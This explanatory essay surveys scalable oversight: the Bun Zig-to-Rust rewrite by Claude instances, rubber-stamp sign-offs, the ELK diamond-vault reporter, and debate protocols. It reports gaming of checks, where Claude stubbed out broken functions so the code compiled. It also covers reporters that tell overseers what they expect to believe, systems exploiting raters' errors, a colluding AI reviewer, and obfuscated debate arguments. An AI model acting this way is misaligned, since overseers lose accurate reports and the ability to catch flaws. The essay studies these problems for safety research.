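# Human understanding as the limit on AI-assisted oversight of more capable AI

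## Overseeing a system that knows more than its overseer

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that looks for ways a weaker overseer can reliably supervise a more capable AI system, usually with help from other AI systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives the two definitions that most of the field goes back to. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined scalable oversight as the problem of making good use of limited human time when training AI models. Bowman and colleagues (2022) shifted the focus to limited human ability, defining it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. A person usually still makes the final decision on whether to accept the work, release it or act on it. The value of this sign-off is in doubt when the person could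 not have done the work and cannot follow all of it.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one such decision. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code, and works at Anthropic, which owns Bun. In May 2026, copies of Anthropic's model Claude translated Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust in eleven days, adding 1,009,272 lines. One Claude instance wrote each piece of code and at least two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the change itself and were told to assume it was wrong. To read all the new lines in eleven days, a person would have had to read more than one line a second without sleeping. Before merging the change, Sumner read a good deal of the new code next to the old, checked that the reviewing instances were catching real discrepancies, and confirmed that Bun's test suite, which has about a million individual checks,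 was passing on every platform. The team later found and fixed 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked before the change and no longer did.

More than two years earlier, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used nearly the same case in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* to show where human supervision would fail. They wrote that people given a million lines of very complicated AI-written code could not reliably tell whether it did what the user intended, whether it was safe to run, or whether the model answered questions about it honestly. Bun was an easier case because the old program defined correct behavior and people had built the tests before the rewrite began.

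The rule that a person must approve each change comes from a time when people wrote the code. In 2008 GitHub, the largest host of shared code, introduced the pull request, a proposed change with a merge button that stayed disabled until another developer approved. GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* still promises developers the final decision. The rule rested on the assumption that some identifiable person could understand, explain and maintain each change. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, describes how AI-written changes weaken that assumption. Respondents said that before approving such changes, they gave more weight to their own reasoning than to tests or explanations. What they do in practice may differ, and a reviewer facing a change as large as the Bun rewrite has little choice but to rely on the tests.

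### The oversight threshold

How dangerous an AI system's mistakes or sabotage are depends partly on who is watching. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model oversight as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to slip past. Each player has an Elo rating, the kind of score that ranks chess players. If the overseer's rating is G and the other system's is H, the overseer wins with probability

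1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

The overseer's chance of winning depends only on the difference between its rating and the system's. With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time, and an overseer 400 points behind wins one game in eleven. The players in the experiments were all language models, so the formula is a way to think about human oversight but doesn't measure it.

The oversight threshold is the level of AI capability above which overseers, even with the help they have, can no longer reliably catch and correct serious failures. In the Elo model, it lies at whatever distance above the overseer's ability makes the chance of failure too high to accept, so strengthening the overseer raises it. Engels and colleagues also allow for tasks that both sides can master completely, such as tic-tac-toe. On such tasks, an overseer could be far behind the AI in general ability without being at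 a disadvantage.

AI assistants strengthen the overseer. Both the assistants and the systems under oversight improve with each generation of models, but the person who signs off does not. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, calls humans slow, scarce and, relative to advanced AIs, dumb. A team of one person and many assistants can oversee increasingly capable systems if it is as good an overseer as its best member. But if the team can act only on what the person is able to assess, better assistants stop helping past some point. Speed raises the same worry. Anthropic already has an automated reviewer that reads proposed code changes, and its *When AI builds itself* warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot review as fast as Claude writes.

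### What there is to understand

Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. A reader can judge a string theory textbook by working through its claims, or by considering its peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it. Most judgments mix the two. A detective believes a detailed alibi partly because it is consistent and partly because few suspects could invent so much consistent detail. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence. So a person approving an output may understand the output itself or the reasons for trusting it. Understanding the consequences of accepting it is a separate matter, since a person can read every word and still fail to foresee them.

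The Bun rewrite had failures of each kind. One regression came from a line that looked the same in both languages. In Zig, the code inside the check on that line runs in every version of the program. The Rust equivalent that Claude used is left out of the version released to users, and this removed a step that Bun's development server needed. A reviewer who didn't know about this difference would have misunderstood the output. Another regression occurred because Claude had left the placeholder 64 where the original used 2,048. Anyone could read that line correctly and still not know its consequences, namely that it cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272 and that real projects would exceed the new limit.

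Partway through the work, Claude treated the instruction to make the code compile as permission to replace broken functions with stubs, so for a while successful compilation was poor evidence that the code worked. Sumner tightened the reviewers' instructions and, before merging, confirmed by hand that the tests were running and that none were being skipped.

Overseers can rely on reasons to trust an output instead of reading it, and they have to when it runs to a million lines. But those reasons depend on what the author is trying to do. In Carlsmith's example, an employer's review process is good enough to catch an employee's accidental bugs but would miss bugs hidden on purpose. The process still works if the employer has separate reasons to think the employee isn't hiding any, but such reasons are harder to find when the author is an AI.

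### Checking and producing

A weaker party can hope to oversee a stronger one only because checking a piece of work sometimes takes far less skill than producing it. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of factoring. Finding two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second.

A small change to the task reverses this. If the task is to produce a large number that is the product of exactly two primes, the producer can easily pick two primes and multiply them. But a checker who receives only the 2,000-digit result would in general have to factor it to confirm this. If the producer also hands over the two primes, the check is easy again. So the difficulty of checking depends a great deal on what evidence comes with the work. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* points out that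 code, too, is tedious to check by reading but quick to check against a thorough set of tests. A claim that a new diet is healthy, by contrast, takes a moment to make and years to test.

AI assistants can supply some of the missing evidence. The alignment researcher Jan Leike argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people are bad at finding subtle bugs in a large code base but much better at judging whether a bug that a second model points out is real. For example, a Claude model reviewing code for Bun found a function that passed a block of memory to another component to be closed later, then freed it immediately. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a competent programmer can see the problem by following a few lines once someone points it out.

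A sign-off is harder to check than a bug report. A person can check a reported bug by looking at one place in the code, but signing off means claiming that no serious bugs remain anywhere. A reviewer who finds nothing more may have found every serious bug or may be unable to find the rest. Repeated rounds of finding and fixing bugs improve the code, but that claim still can't be checked by looking in one place. An author who wants to hide a flaw also has the advantage of choosing where to put it.

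### When a sign-off is a rubber stamp

A rubber stamp is a sign-off that carries no information about whether the work is sound beyond what the AI's recommendation already gave. Let S be the event that the work is sound, R the AI's recommendation and V the human verdict. The verdict is a rubber stamp if

P(S | R, V) = P(S | R),

so that someone who knows the recommendation learns nothing more about S by hearing the verdict.

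Suppose a reviewing AI recommends 100 changes, of which 5 are unsound. A person who approves all 100 is a rubber stamp. So is a person who rejects 10 at random, because on average 5% of the rejected changes will be unsound, the same share as in the whole batch. A person who rejects 10 and catches 3 of the 5 unsound changes is not a rubber stamp, because 30% of the rejected changes are unsound, compared with about 2% of the approved ones. Occasional disagreement therefore doesn't prove independent judgment. Effort doesn't prove it either, since a reviewer who studies every change for a day and then approves them all provides no more information about which changes are sound than one who approves them all without looking.

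In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) test whether experts add anything to an algorithm. They took emergency physicians' decisions to admit or discharge patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, and paired patients whose inputs to a standard risk score were nearly the same. They then repeatedly swapped the decisions within pairs at random and compared the shuffled decisions with the real ones. If the physicians had added nothing, the shuffled decisions would have matched the patients' outcomes about as well. The shuffled decisions matched less well, which suggests the physicians added something even though the risk score was arguably more accurate than they were. An overseer can therefore be less accurate than the machine and still be worth consulting. But physicians can get extra information by talking to the patient. A person reviewing the work of a more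 capable AI system, with access to the same files, has no such obvious source.

Departing from an AI's advice can also make decisions worse. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports an experiment in which an AI's predictions carried about 65% of the information value available for a decision, while people's unaided decisions carried about 15%. When the same people could see the AI's predictions, their decisions carried 30%, less than half of what they would have carried had the people copied the AI. An overseer's best decision adds information to the AI's recommendation while keeping the information already in it.

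*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes remedies that include having people record a judgment before they see the system's recommendation, and auditing a sample of the cases where they agreed with it. Such an audit needs someone who can establish, at least afterwards, which work was sound, and there may be no such person when the work is beyond everyone's ability.

### Feedback, debate and the two gaps

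Human verdicts also shape AI systems through training from human feedback. People rate a model's outputs, and training reinforces behavior that earns high ratings and discourages behavior that earns low ones. Burns and colleagues note that this is very effective when the raters can tell good behavior from bad. When they cannot, the ratings reward whatever looks good to them, so a mistaken approval lets one bad piece of work through and also reinforces the behavior that produced it.

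In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks one. Its backers hope that each debater will expose the other's false claims in terms the judge can follow. In consultancy, one AI system argues for a single assigned answer, and the judge may question it. In many experiments the assigned answer is wrong half the time. Researchers use consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary human feedback, as the speaker explains in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, so consultancy is the baseline that debate must outperform.

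To test either procedure, researchers need a judge who knows less than the AI, which they have arranged in two ways. The more common design creates an information gap. The debaters have read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, and the judge sees only the passages they quote. This judge could understand the story if allowed to read it. The other design creates an ability gap, where the judge could not follow or do the work even with full access. For example, a weaker language model judges a stronger one's answers to hard exam questions, with no text withheld. Overseeing systems that surpass people involves an ability gap, so good results with hidden stories apply to it only in part. Neither design exactly matches the position of Sumner, who could check any one file but not a million lines.

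### Five views

People disagree about where decisions like the Bun merge lead. Some think human understanding limits oversight, and that approval beyond that limit is meaningless no matter how many AI assistants support it. Advocates of debate think a judge can settle questions far too hard for them to answer alone if capable AI systems argue both sides. Others think understanding is unnecessary wherever tests or formal proofs can check the results. Some would let AI systems do the judging once people have good enough reason to trust them. Others, including Bodkin and colleagues, want work to stop when the people responsible for it can no longer explain it.

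Part of the disagreement is about the standard for meaningful human control, specifically how much a person has to understand. Most of the rest is about evidence: how accurate non-experts become with AI help, whether that help keeps pace as the ability gap grows, how often assisted people judge for themselves and how often they defer, what AI systems learn when training rewards them for winning human approval, and whether people can keep up with the volume of work that now needs their sign-off.

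## The view that human understanding sets a ceiling on oversight

An overseer can reject a piece of work only for faults that the overseer is able to recognize. People who hold the ceiling view think this limits which AI systems anyone can safely oversee, however many AI assistants the overseer has. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues for it in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. The alignment researcher John Wentworth does so in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the most general claim, that some AI decisions have no explanation that is both accurate and comprehensible to people. Put together, their case runs as follows:

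1. Some serious failures are invisible to the judge, who would miss them even after examining the work carefully.
2. Help from AI assistants reaches the judge only as claims, which the judge must also assess.
3. Selecting AI work for human approval removes the visible failures and favors the invisible ones.
4. So adding assistants does not lift the limit.

Hardly anyone disputes that unaided people miss things. The dispute is about whether help gets around this.

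### Failures the judge cannot see

Yudkowsky gives two reasons for the first premise. First, an AI that is better than people in some domain will consider options that people don't think of. Second, its outputs affect the world through processes that nobody fully understands, so people "cannot inspect an AGI's output to determine whether the consequences will be good". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across most domains.) He compares the overseer to someone in the thirteenth century who sees the design of an air conditioner. The design is complete and correct, and nothing has been withheld. The person still has an ability gap, because the machine relies on physical laws they don't know, and so they can't work out why the air comes out cold.

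The thirteenth-century owner could still test the machine by switching it on and feeling the cold air. Yudkowsky answers that people can't learn from a test that kills them, so they have to get the most dangerous systems right on the "first critical try". He also claims that an AI whose plans people fully understand in advance must be much weaker than people in that domain. That is too strong as a general rule. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) describes a chess program that justifies giving up its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in twelve moves. A player who would never have found the sacrifice might well follow the proof. Yudkowsky's claim is more plausible for something like a new biological agent, whose effects don't end after a fixed number of steps.

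Wentworth is more concerned with failures that people miss because they don't know what to look for. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he says that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find defects that he hadn't noticed and that would have been worth paying to fix. A badly placed screen, for example, gives him a sore neck hours later, and it takes some investigation to connect the two. Buyers who don't notice such defects don't reward companies for removing them. He expects AI-written safety research to have the same kind of defects.

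Critics replied under the post that Wentworth had refuted the wrong claim, since checking something can be hard and still be easier than producing it. A buyer who couldn't build a chair can still tell that it is comfortable, and that makes buying chairs worthwhile. Wentworth answered that people can't outsource alignment if there is even one property that they need for survival and can't easily verify. His candidates include whether a system is strategically deceiving people, whether it builds another AI, and whether its concept of "human" or "dead" extends to new situations the way ours does.

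Mark Xu, an alignment researcher, objected that strategic deception covers many behaviors, some of which people can detect. Finding those would show how often a training process produces deceptive systems, and developers could then stop and change the process. But he thought that selecting against the deception people can find had a pretty low chance of making a powerful system safe. The two men agree that some important properties are hard to verify, but disagree about how much people can infer from the ones they can verify.

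### Accurate or comprehensible

Yampolskiy uses "unexplainability" to mean that certain decisions cannot be explained in a way that is both "100% accurate and comprehensible", and "incomprehensibility" to mean that no human can completely understand any fully accurate explanation of such decisions. He imagines a neural network that approves or rejects mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that lists all hundred facts and every weight in the network is accurate but useless to a reader. If it mentions only the two most important facts, it is readable but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and could have changed the result.

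Yampolskiy supports this with an argument from data compression. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the full model while keeping everything relevant to the decision. But there are 2^N strings of N bits and only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. Some decisions therefore have no shorter accurate explanation. He adds that giving the explanation to another AI doesn't help, because that AI would receive either a simplification or what amounts to a copy of the original model.

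The mathematics is sound, but an overseer rarely needs a lossless explanation. To find out whether an applicant's race affected a mortgage decision, for example, an overseer can change that entry and run the network again. The counting argument shows that some decisions have no short lossless explanation, but it doesn't show that a short explanation would leave out the facts relevant to safety. Yampolskiy supports that claim with a different argument, that a superintelligence would use concepts that even the smartest human couldn't understand, much as a small child can't understand quantum physics. This prediction about future AI systems is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

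### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the clearest illustration of the ceiling, although it was written to find a way past it. It describes a hypothetical AI system that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show next from the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions that lead to videos people would rate highly. Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look perfect. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its internal calculations.

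The natural remedy is to ask the AI. Developers could add a second output, the reporter, which reads the AI's calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train the reporter on cases people can judge with confidence, including clumsy tampering in plain view, and hope that its answers stay honest in harder cases.

Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator converts what the predictor has worked out about the room into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer. Their answers to the question about the diamond compare as follows:

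| What happens | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it after obvious camera tampering | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it after tampering no person could detect | Yes | No | Yes |

Let h(x) be what a person concludes about case x, and t(x) what the direct translator reports. The training labels come from people, so training pushes the reporter's answers toward h(x). In every case that people judge correctly,

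h(x) = t(x),

so both reporters make the same errors, namely none, and the labels give training no reason to prefer either. More examples like the first three rows wouldn't help. A correctly labeled example of the fourth row would separate the two reporters, but people would label it "yes". Labeling mistakes make matters worse, because the human simulator reproduces them and so scores higher than the honest reporter.

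Christiano and colleagues then look for ways to label the fourth row correctly. One is to have a trusted person do the tampering and supply the label. Suppose people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera, and the trusted person exploits number 9 while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulates the observer gets this case wrong, but one that simulates a person who checks all hundred gets it right. That second reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no person knows.

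The next attempt is to give the operator AI assistants. Christiano and colleagues assume that these assistants are honest and teach people as much new science as they can. The operator now understands more attacks and can label more cases. However, the predictor gained its knowledge through automatic adjustment during training, which may take far fewer resources than making discoveries in steps that people can follow. With any practical amount of resources, some of that knowledge may remain beyond even the assisted operator. A reporter that simulates this operator would then pass every test but give a false answer about an attack just outside the operator's understanding. The assistants let people check more cases, but the two reporters still agree on every case that people can check.

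Christiano and colleagues don't predict that training would produce the human simulator. They wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected any strategy for which they could describe a plausible failure, even an unlikely one. They were optimistic about finding a solution, possibly by changing how training chooses between reporters that give the same answers. This proved difficult too. *ELK prize results*, from a contest run by their organization, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes one idea, which was to reward reporters whose answers vary more. A human simulator could earn that reward by choosing at random among the situations a person would consider possible.

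### How much assistants can change

The vault example also shows that "invisible" is ambiguous. A judge working alone may miss a failure but recognize it once someone points it out. Jan Leike gives such an example in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, where a second model finds a software bug and a person then confirms it. Assistants can help with every failure of this kind. The conclusion that they can't raise the ceiling holds only for failures that the judge would still not recognize after hearing the best available explanation. On this argument, assistants can take a judge up to the ceiling, which may be far above what the judge could manage alone, but not beyond it.

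The height of this ceiling depends largely on how well people can assess claims they couldn't have come up with. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (Clymer, 2025) summarizes the pessimistic case with an example. In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how suddenly AI would take off, and other people were confused about who was right. Arguments between AIs could leave their judges similarly confused. By contrast, a critical review posted under Wentworth's 2023 essay argues that if understanding a good idea were no easier than inventing it, anyone who solved alignment would be unable to convince other people, and open debate would never favor true ideas. Both points are fair, and they suggest that the height of the ceiling varies by subject. An obfuscated argument, in which no one can find the faulty step, is a more precise version of the pessimists'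 worry.

The judge also has to decide whether the assistants are honest. In *Godzilla Strategies*, Wentworth compares using one AI to oversee another to asking Godzilla to stop Mega-Godzilla from terrorizing Tokyo. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that checks another AI's designs and lets a dangerous design through in return for a share of what the other AI gains. The vault example is more troubling because the problem remains even when the assistants are honest.

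The third premise has a weak form and a strong form. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 pieces of work, 100 of them seriously flawed, and the judge can see the flaws in 80 of those. If the judge rejects those 80 and approves the rest, the share of flawed work falls from 10% to about 2.2%. If assistants help the judge catch another 15, it falls to about 0.6%. Oversight has then worked well by most standards, but no one who looks at the approved work will see the flaws in the five remaining pieces, and one of those flaws could be catastrophic.

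This weak form follows from simple arithmetic and applies to any judge with blind spots. The strong form is the claim that training for approval also increases the number of invisible failures. Yudkowsky's reason is that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", which a capable system can learn along with the raters' actual preferences. Scott Emmons describes a formal model of this in a podcast interview, AXRP's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), but how often it happens in practice is an empirical question.

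The first premise also mixes a mathematical claim with an empirical one. Rice's theorem says that no procedure, and so no human or AI judge, can decide for every program whether it has a given nontrivial behavior. But as Evan Hubinger pointed out in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, a judge can still check for some feature of a program's mechanism that guarantees the behavior. A judge can also reject any program that is too tangled to check. Whether the failures of real AI systems will be both dangerous and impossible for humans to recognize is an empirical question. The second premise is true by definition if the judge relies only on reports. It doesn't cover other kinds of help, such as a change to training that favors the direct translator, although someone must still judge whether that change worked.

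People who hold this view make different claims. Yampolskiy argues that the limit applies in principle to every human. Yudkowsky says people could in principle overcome all the difficulties he describes, given a hundred years and unlimited retries. Wentworth thinks there is a significant chance that people will successfully outsource most alignment work to AI, though he doesn't expect it.

### Relying on experts

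One objection is that people already depend on experts whose reasoning they cannot follow. For example, most patients come through anesthesia safely without understanding it. Commenters on Wentworth's posts noted that civilization depends on this kind of deference.

Wentworth replies that it takes some expertise to recognize an expert. He quotes the programmer and investor Paul Graham, who argued that American cars were ugly because people with bad taste ran the companies. They couldn't identify a good designer from a portfolio, and they couldn't rely on awards, which mostly reflected fashion. Similarly, people who can't tell good alignment research from bad can't train an AI to produce the good kind. They may not even know what to ask for, like the client in the comedy video that opens Wentworth's essay, who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them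 in green ink. A client who hires the wrong expert often doesn't find out, and so never tries to fix the problem.

This reply is weaker where failures eventually become obvious. Patients can trust anesthetists partly because deaths on the operating table are hard to miss, and medicine has had a long time to learn from them. But Yudkowsky worries about failures that stay hidden until it is too late to correct them, and the reply is stronger there. Carlsmith takes some comfort in other sciences facing similar evaluation problems, since this gives people strong economic reasons to solve them. But he notes that mistakes in those fields may matter less, and that the solutions may arrive too late for alignment research.

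Wentworth proposes that the people doing the outsourcing learn more about alignment themselves. He expects even partial knowledge to help, because it will usually let them catch a few more mistakes.

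## The view that a limited judge can settle hard questions with AI help

Supporters of debate think people can judge a great deal of expert work without learning the subject first. They would have a second AI system look for mistakes in what the first says, and ask a person to decide only their final point of disagreement. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) originally proposed a version in which the debaters take turns making short statements and the judge picks the one who gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each debater only for winning. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

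"AI Safety via Debate" first uses the example of choosing a vacation. One debater, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans toward Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hadn't thought of the passport and didn't know about the faster service, but can weigh each point once a debater raises it. The debate ends when one side believes nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind.

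### Halving the dispute

Debate could also settle questions whose full answer is too long for the judge to go through. Suppose the debaters disagree about the sum of 1,024 numbers on a list, and the judge has time to look up only one number. The true total is 50,000, but one debater, Alice, claims 50,007.

1. Alice gives a subtotal for each half of the list, 24,900 and 25,107. The judge checks that they add up to her total. Since the total is false, at least one subtotal must be false too.
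2. Bob has added up the list himself, so he knows that the second half comes to 25,100. He names that half.
3. Alice splits the second half into two quarters and gives subtotals of 12,600 and 12,507. Again at least one must be false, and Bob names it.
4. After ten rounds, the disputed part of the list has shrunk to a single number. Alice says it is 38. The judge looks it up, finds 31 and declares Bob the winner.

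The judge has done ten small additions and looked up one number. If Alice had given the true total and true subtotals, Bob would have had to challenge a true subtotal each time, and the last number would have been what Alice said it was. So her best strategy is to tell the truth from the start. Doubling the list adds only one round, so a list of about a million numbers takes twenty rounds.

Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers in a range of 2^n numbers. The dispute takes n rounds, and the judge then tests whether one number is prime. For large n, no person or computer could check every number in the range.

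This partly answers the argument that the judge must assess whatever the assistants say. The judge assesses only the claims along one path and relies on the opponent to choose that path well. When Alice loses, the judge understands why, because one of her numbers was false. When she wins, the judge has seen one correct number out of 1,024, which on its own is very weak evidence about the total. Most of the judge's confidence comes from believing that Bob could have found a false half if there was one, and had a strong incentive to do so.

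In its 2025 paper on the safety of artificial general intelligence, Google DeepMind calls the general goal amplified oversight. It wants the feedback an AI system receives to be as close as possible to what a person would give if they understood all the reasons for the system's output. A debate could produce that feedback without the judge ever gaining that understanding. The speaker in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* hopes for more. He or she wants every answer people rely on to be traceable to something a human fully understood, with little deference to the model. In the sum example, the judge meets this standard when rejecting a false total, but not when accepting a true one.

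### What debate can decide in theory

Irving and colleagues measure the power of debate with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which means its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or cube. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Some of these problems may need far more steps than any computer could carry out, such as finding perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

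Their theorem is that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with which a debate gives the right answer, provided both sides play optimally and the number of statements may grow polynomially with the question. Let H be the judge's verdict, with 1 meaning yes, and q the question. A judge working alone computes H(q). If an AI system can offer one piece of evidence x, the answer is yes when

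∃x H(q, x) = 1,

that is, when some evidence would convince the judge. If an opponent may reply with y, the answer is yes when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

so Alice needs a statement that survives every possible reply. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for all" and lets the same judge settle harder problems. With polynomially many rounds, these formulas cover all of PSPACE.

Go shows why this view is plausible. A novice can't tell which of two opening moves is better, but can watch two very strong players finish the game from there and count the score.

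The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who follows the rules without error. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy, and say that whether debate works with real people and real AI systems is an empirical question. Their first test, in 2018, was very small and used a program as the judge. The program had to recognize a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, it sided with the honest one 88.9% of the time. Because the judge was a program that lacked information, the test provides little evidence about how well people can judge debaters more capable than they are.

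### When no one can find the false half

Bob won the dispute about the sum because he could add each half. Now suppose that each of the 1,024 numbers is the result of a long calculation, and that there is time to do only one of them, for the judge at the end. Alice used a shortcut to fill in the list and got one number wrong. Both debaters know from long experience with such lists that her total is wrong, but neither knows where the mistake is.

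Alice again gives two subtotals. Bob knows that one of them is false, but he can only guess which. He has to guess again in every later round, so the probability that he ends up at the false number is

(1/2)^10 = 1/1,024.

In the other 1,023 cases out of 1,024, the judge checks a correct number and Alice wins with a false total.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described this problem and called such arguments obfuscated. The judge can't solve it by believing Bob when he says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a true total. Even if the total is false, almost every number the judge checks will be correct, so the judge would have to check much of the list to tell a false total from a true one.

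Barnes and Christiano also show how to build such an argument for any false claim F. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and then asserts both

A and A ⇒ F.

A dishonest debater can defend a false claim F by asserting A and "A implies F". Exactly one of these assertions is false. If A is true, then "A implies F" is false, and if A is false, then "A implies F" is true, because in logic a false statement implies every statement. An opponent has to know whether A is true to know which assertion to challenge. The dishonest debater can then defend each assertion with two more of the same kind, until a single false statement is hidden among thousands.

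Factoring is an example. A quick test can show that a number with hundreds of digits isn't prime without finding its factors. Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime because it has no factors below some point and none above it. Bob knows that one of these statements is false, but if he could always tell which, he could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would fool a judge for long, because it looks so different from an honest argument. They were more worried by debates people held about physics problems. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every problem they had studied, and nothing obvious distinguished these arguments from honest ones.

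Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a debate only when a random search of the argument would find a flaw if there were one, either because the argument is short or because its conclusion can be wrong only if many of its steps are wrong. For debaters limited to polynomial time, this shrinks the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to MA. Roughly, MA contains the problems whose answers have a written proof that a checker with access to random numbers can verify in polynomial time. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no such justification. An expert can often be 90% sure of an answer but unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that would justify that confidence to a layperson.

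### Writing out the whole argument

One reply is to remove Bob's need to guess. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) have Alice write out her entire argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob reads it and points to a step he thinks is wrong, and a person judges that step. In the harder version of the sum, Alice would have to show all 1,024 calculations in full, and Bob could find the faulty one by reading through them.

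If a problem takes T steps to solve, an honest debater using the protocol can win in about T log T steps, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however large T is. For example, a company training an AI system to draft contracts could show a human rater the same small number of sentences whether the contract had ten pages or a thousand.

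The proofs also cover human judgments that vary by chance. In the version that *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes, Alice states a probability for each next step of the computation, and Bob can stop her at any step he disputes. The verifier then samples human judgments to decide who is right about that step. The guarantee applies when small changes in these probabilities have a limited effect on the computation's result.

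The main assumption is that the AI system can produce a complete argument that people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be much too long to produce even when the AI's reasoning is short, because an AI system may take one step where a person would need a million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have therefore solved the problem for arguments that someone can write out in full, which are roughly the ones Barnes and Christiano already thought debate could handle. The original hope was that debate could settle questions without anyone having to write out the full argument.

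### Making the debaters state their doubts

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) return to that hope in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* and change Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, now gives a probability that each is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks one probability and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. A person judges the last claim. Alice gains points only when she is right about the direction of Bob's error.

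In the sum with one hidden mistake, Bob can say that each number has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being wrong and still be certain that the total is wrong. Alice doesn't know where the mistake is either, so she can't show that any of his probabilities is unreasonable. She therefore earns almost nothing, and her obfuscated argument no longer wins.

But an honest Alice with a true total has the same difficulty. A dishonest Bob could give exactly the same probabilities, and he would be off by only 1/1,024 on any number she picked. The protocol therefore works only for arguments that are stable. Suppose that each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of differing from the truth. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every such ε,

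P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ · ε.

For the whole sum, ρ is 1,024, because a 1 in 1,024 chance of error in each number can make the total certain to be wrong. If 200 out of 300 studies found that a drug works, about 50 of those 200 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. That is one in four, so ρ is only 4.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice earns at least a guaranteed payoff against any Bob if she has a stable argument and can answer every smaller claim in it. They also prove that if Alice is dishonest, some Bob can keep her payoff low with not much more computing power than she has, whether or not her argument is stable. This second guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge could still be misled on some of them. The computing power Bob needs also grows exponentially with the number of smaller claims in each round, so that number has to stay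 small. In July 2026 they corrected an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier preprint's definition of stability.

The protocol rejects a true answer if the only arguments for it are unstable. This is safer than accepting a false answer, but it leaves the question unsettled.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. Alice says which of her smaller claims are true. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in them, and she loses at once if it is too sensitive. Otherwise he picks one of the claims at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument. He doesn't have to know which claims are false. If Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support some conclusion when most don't, at least a quarter of the papers she counts as supporting it don't, so a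 random pick among those papers catches her at least one time in four.

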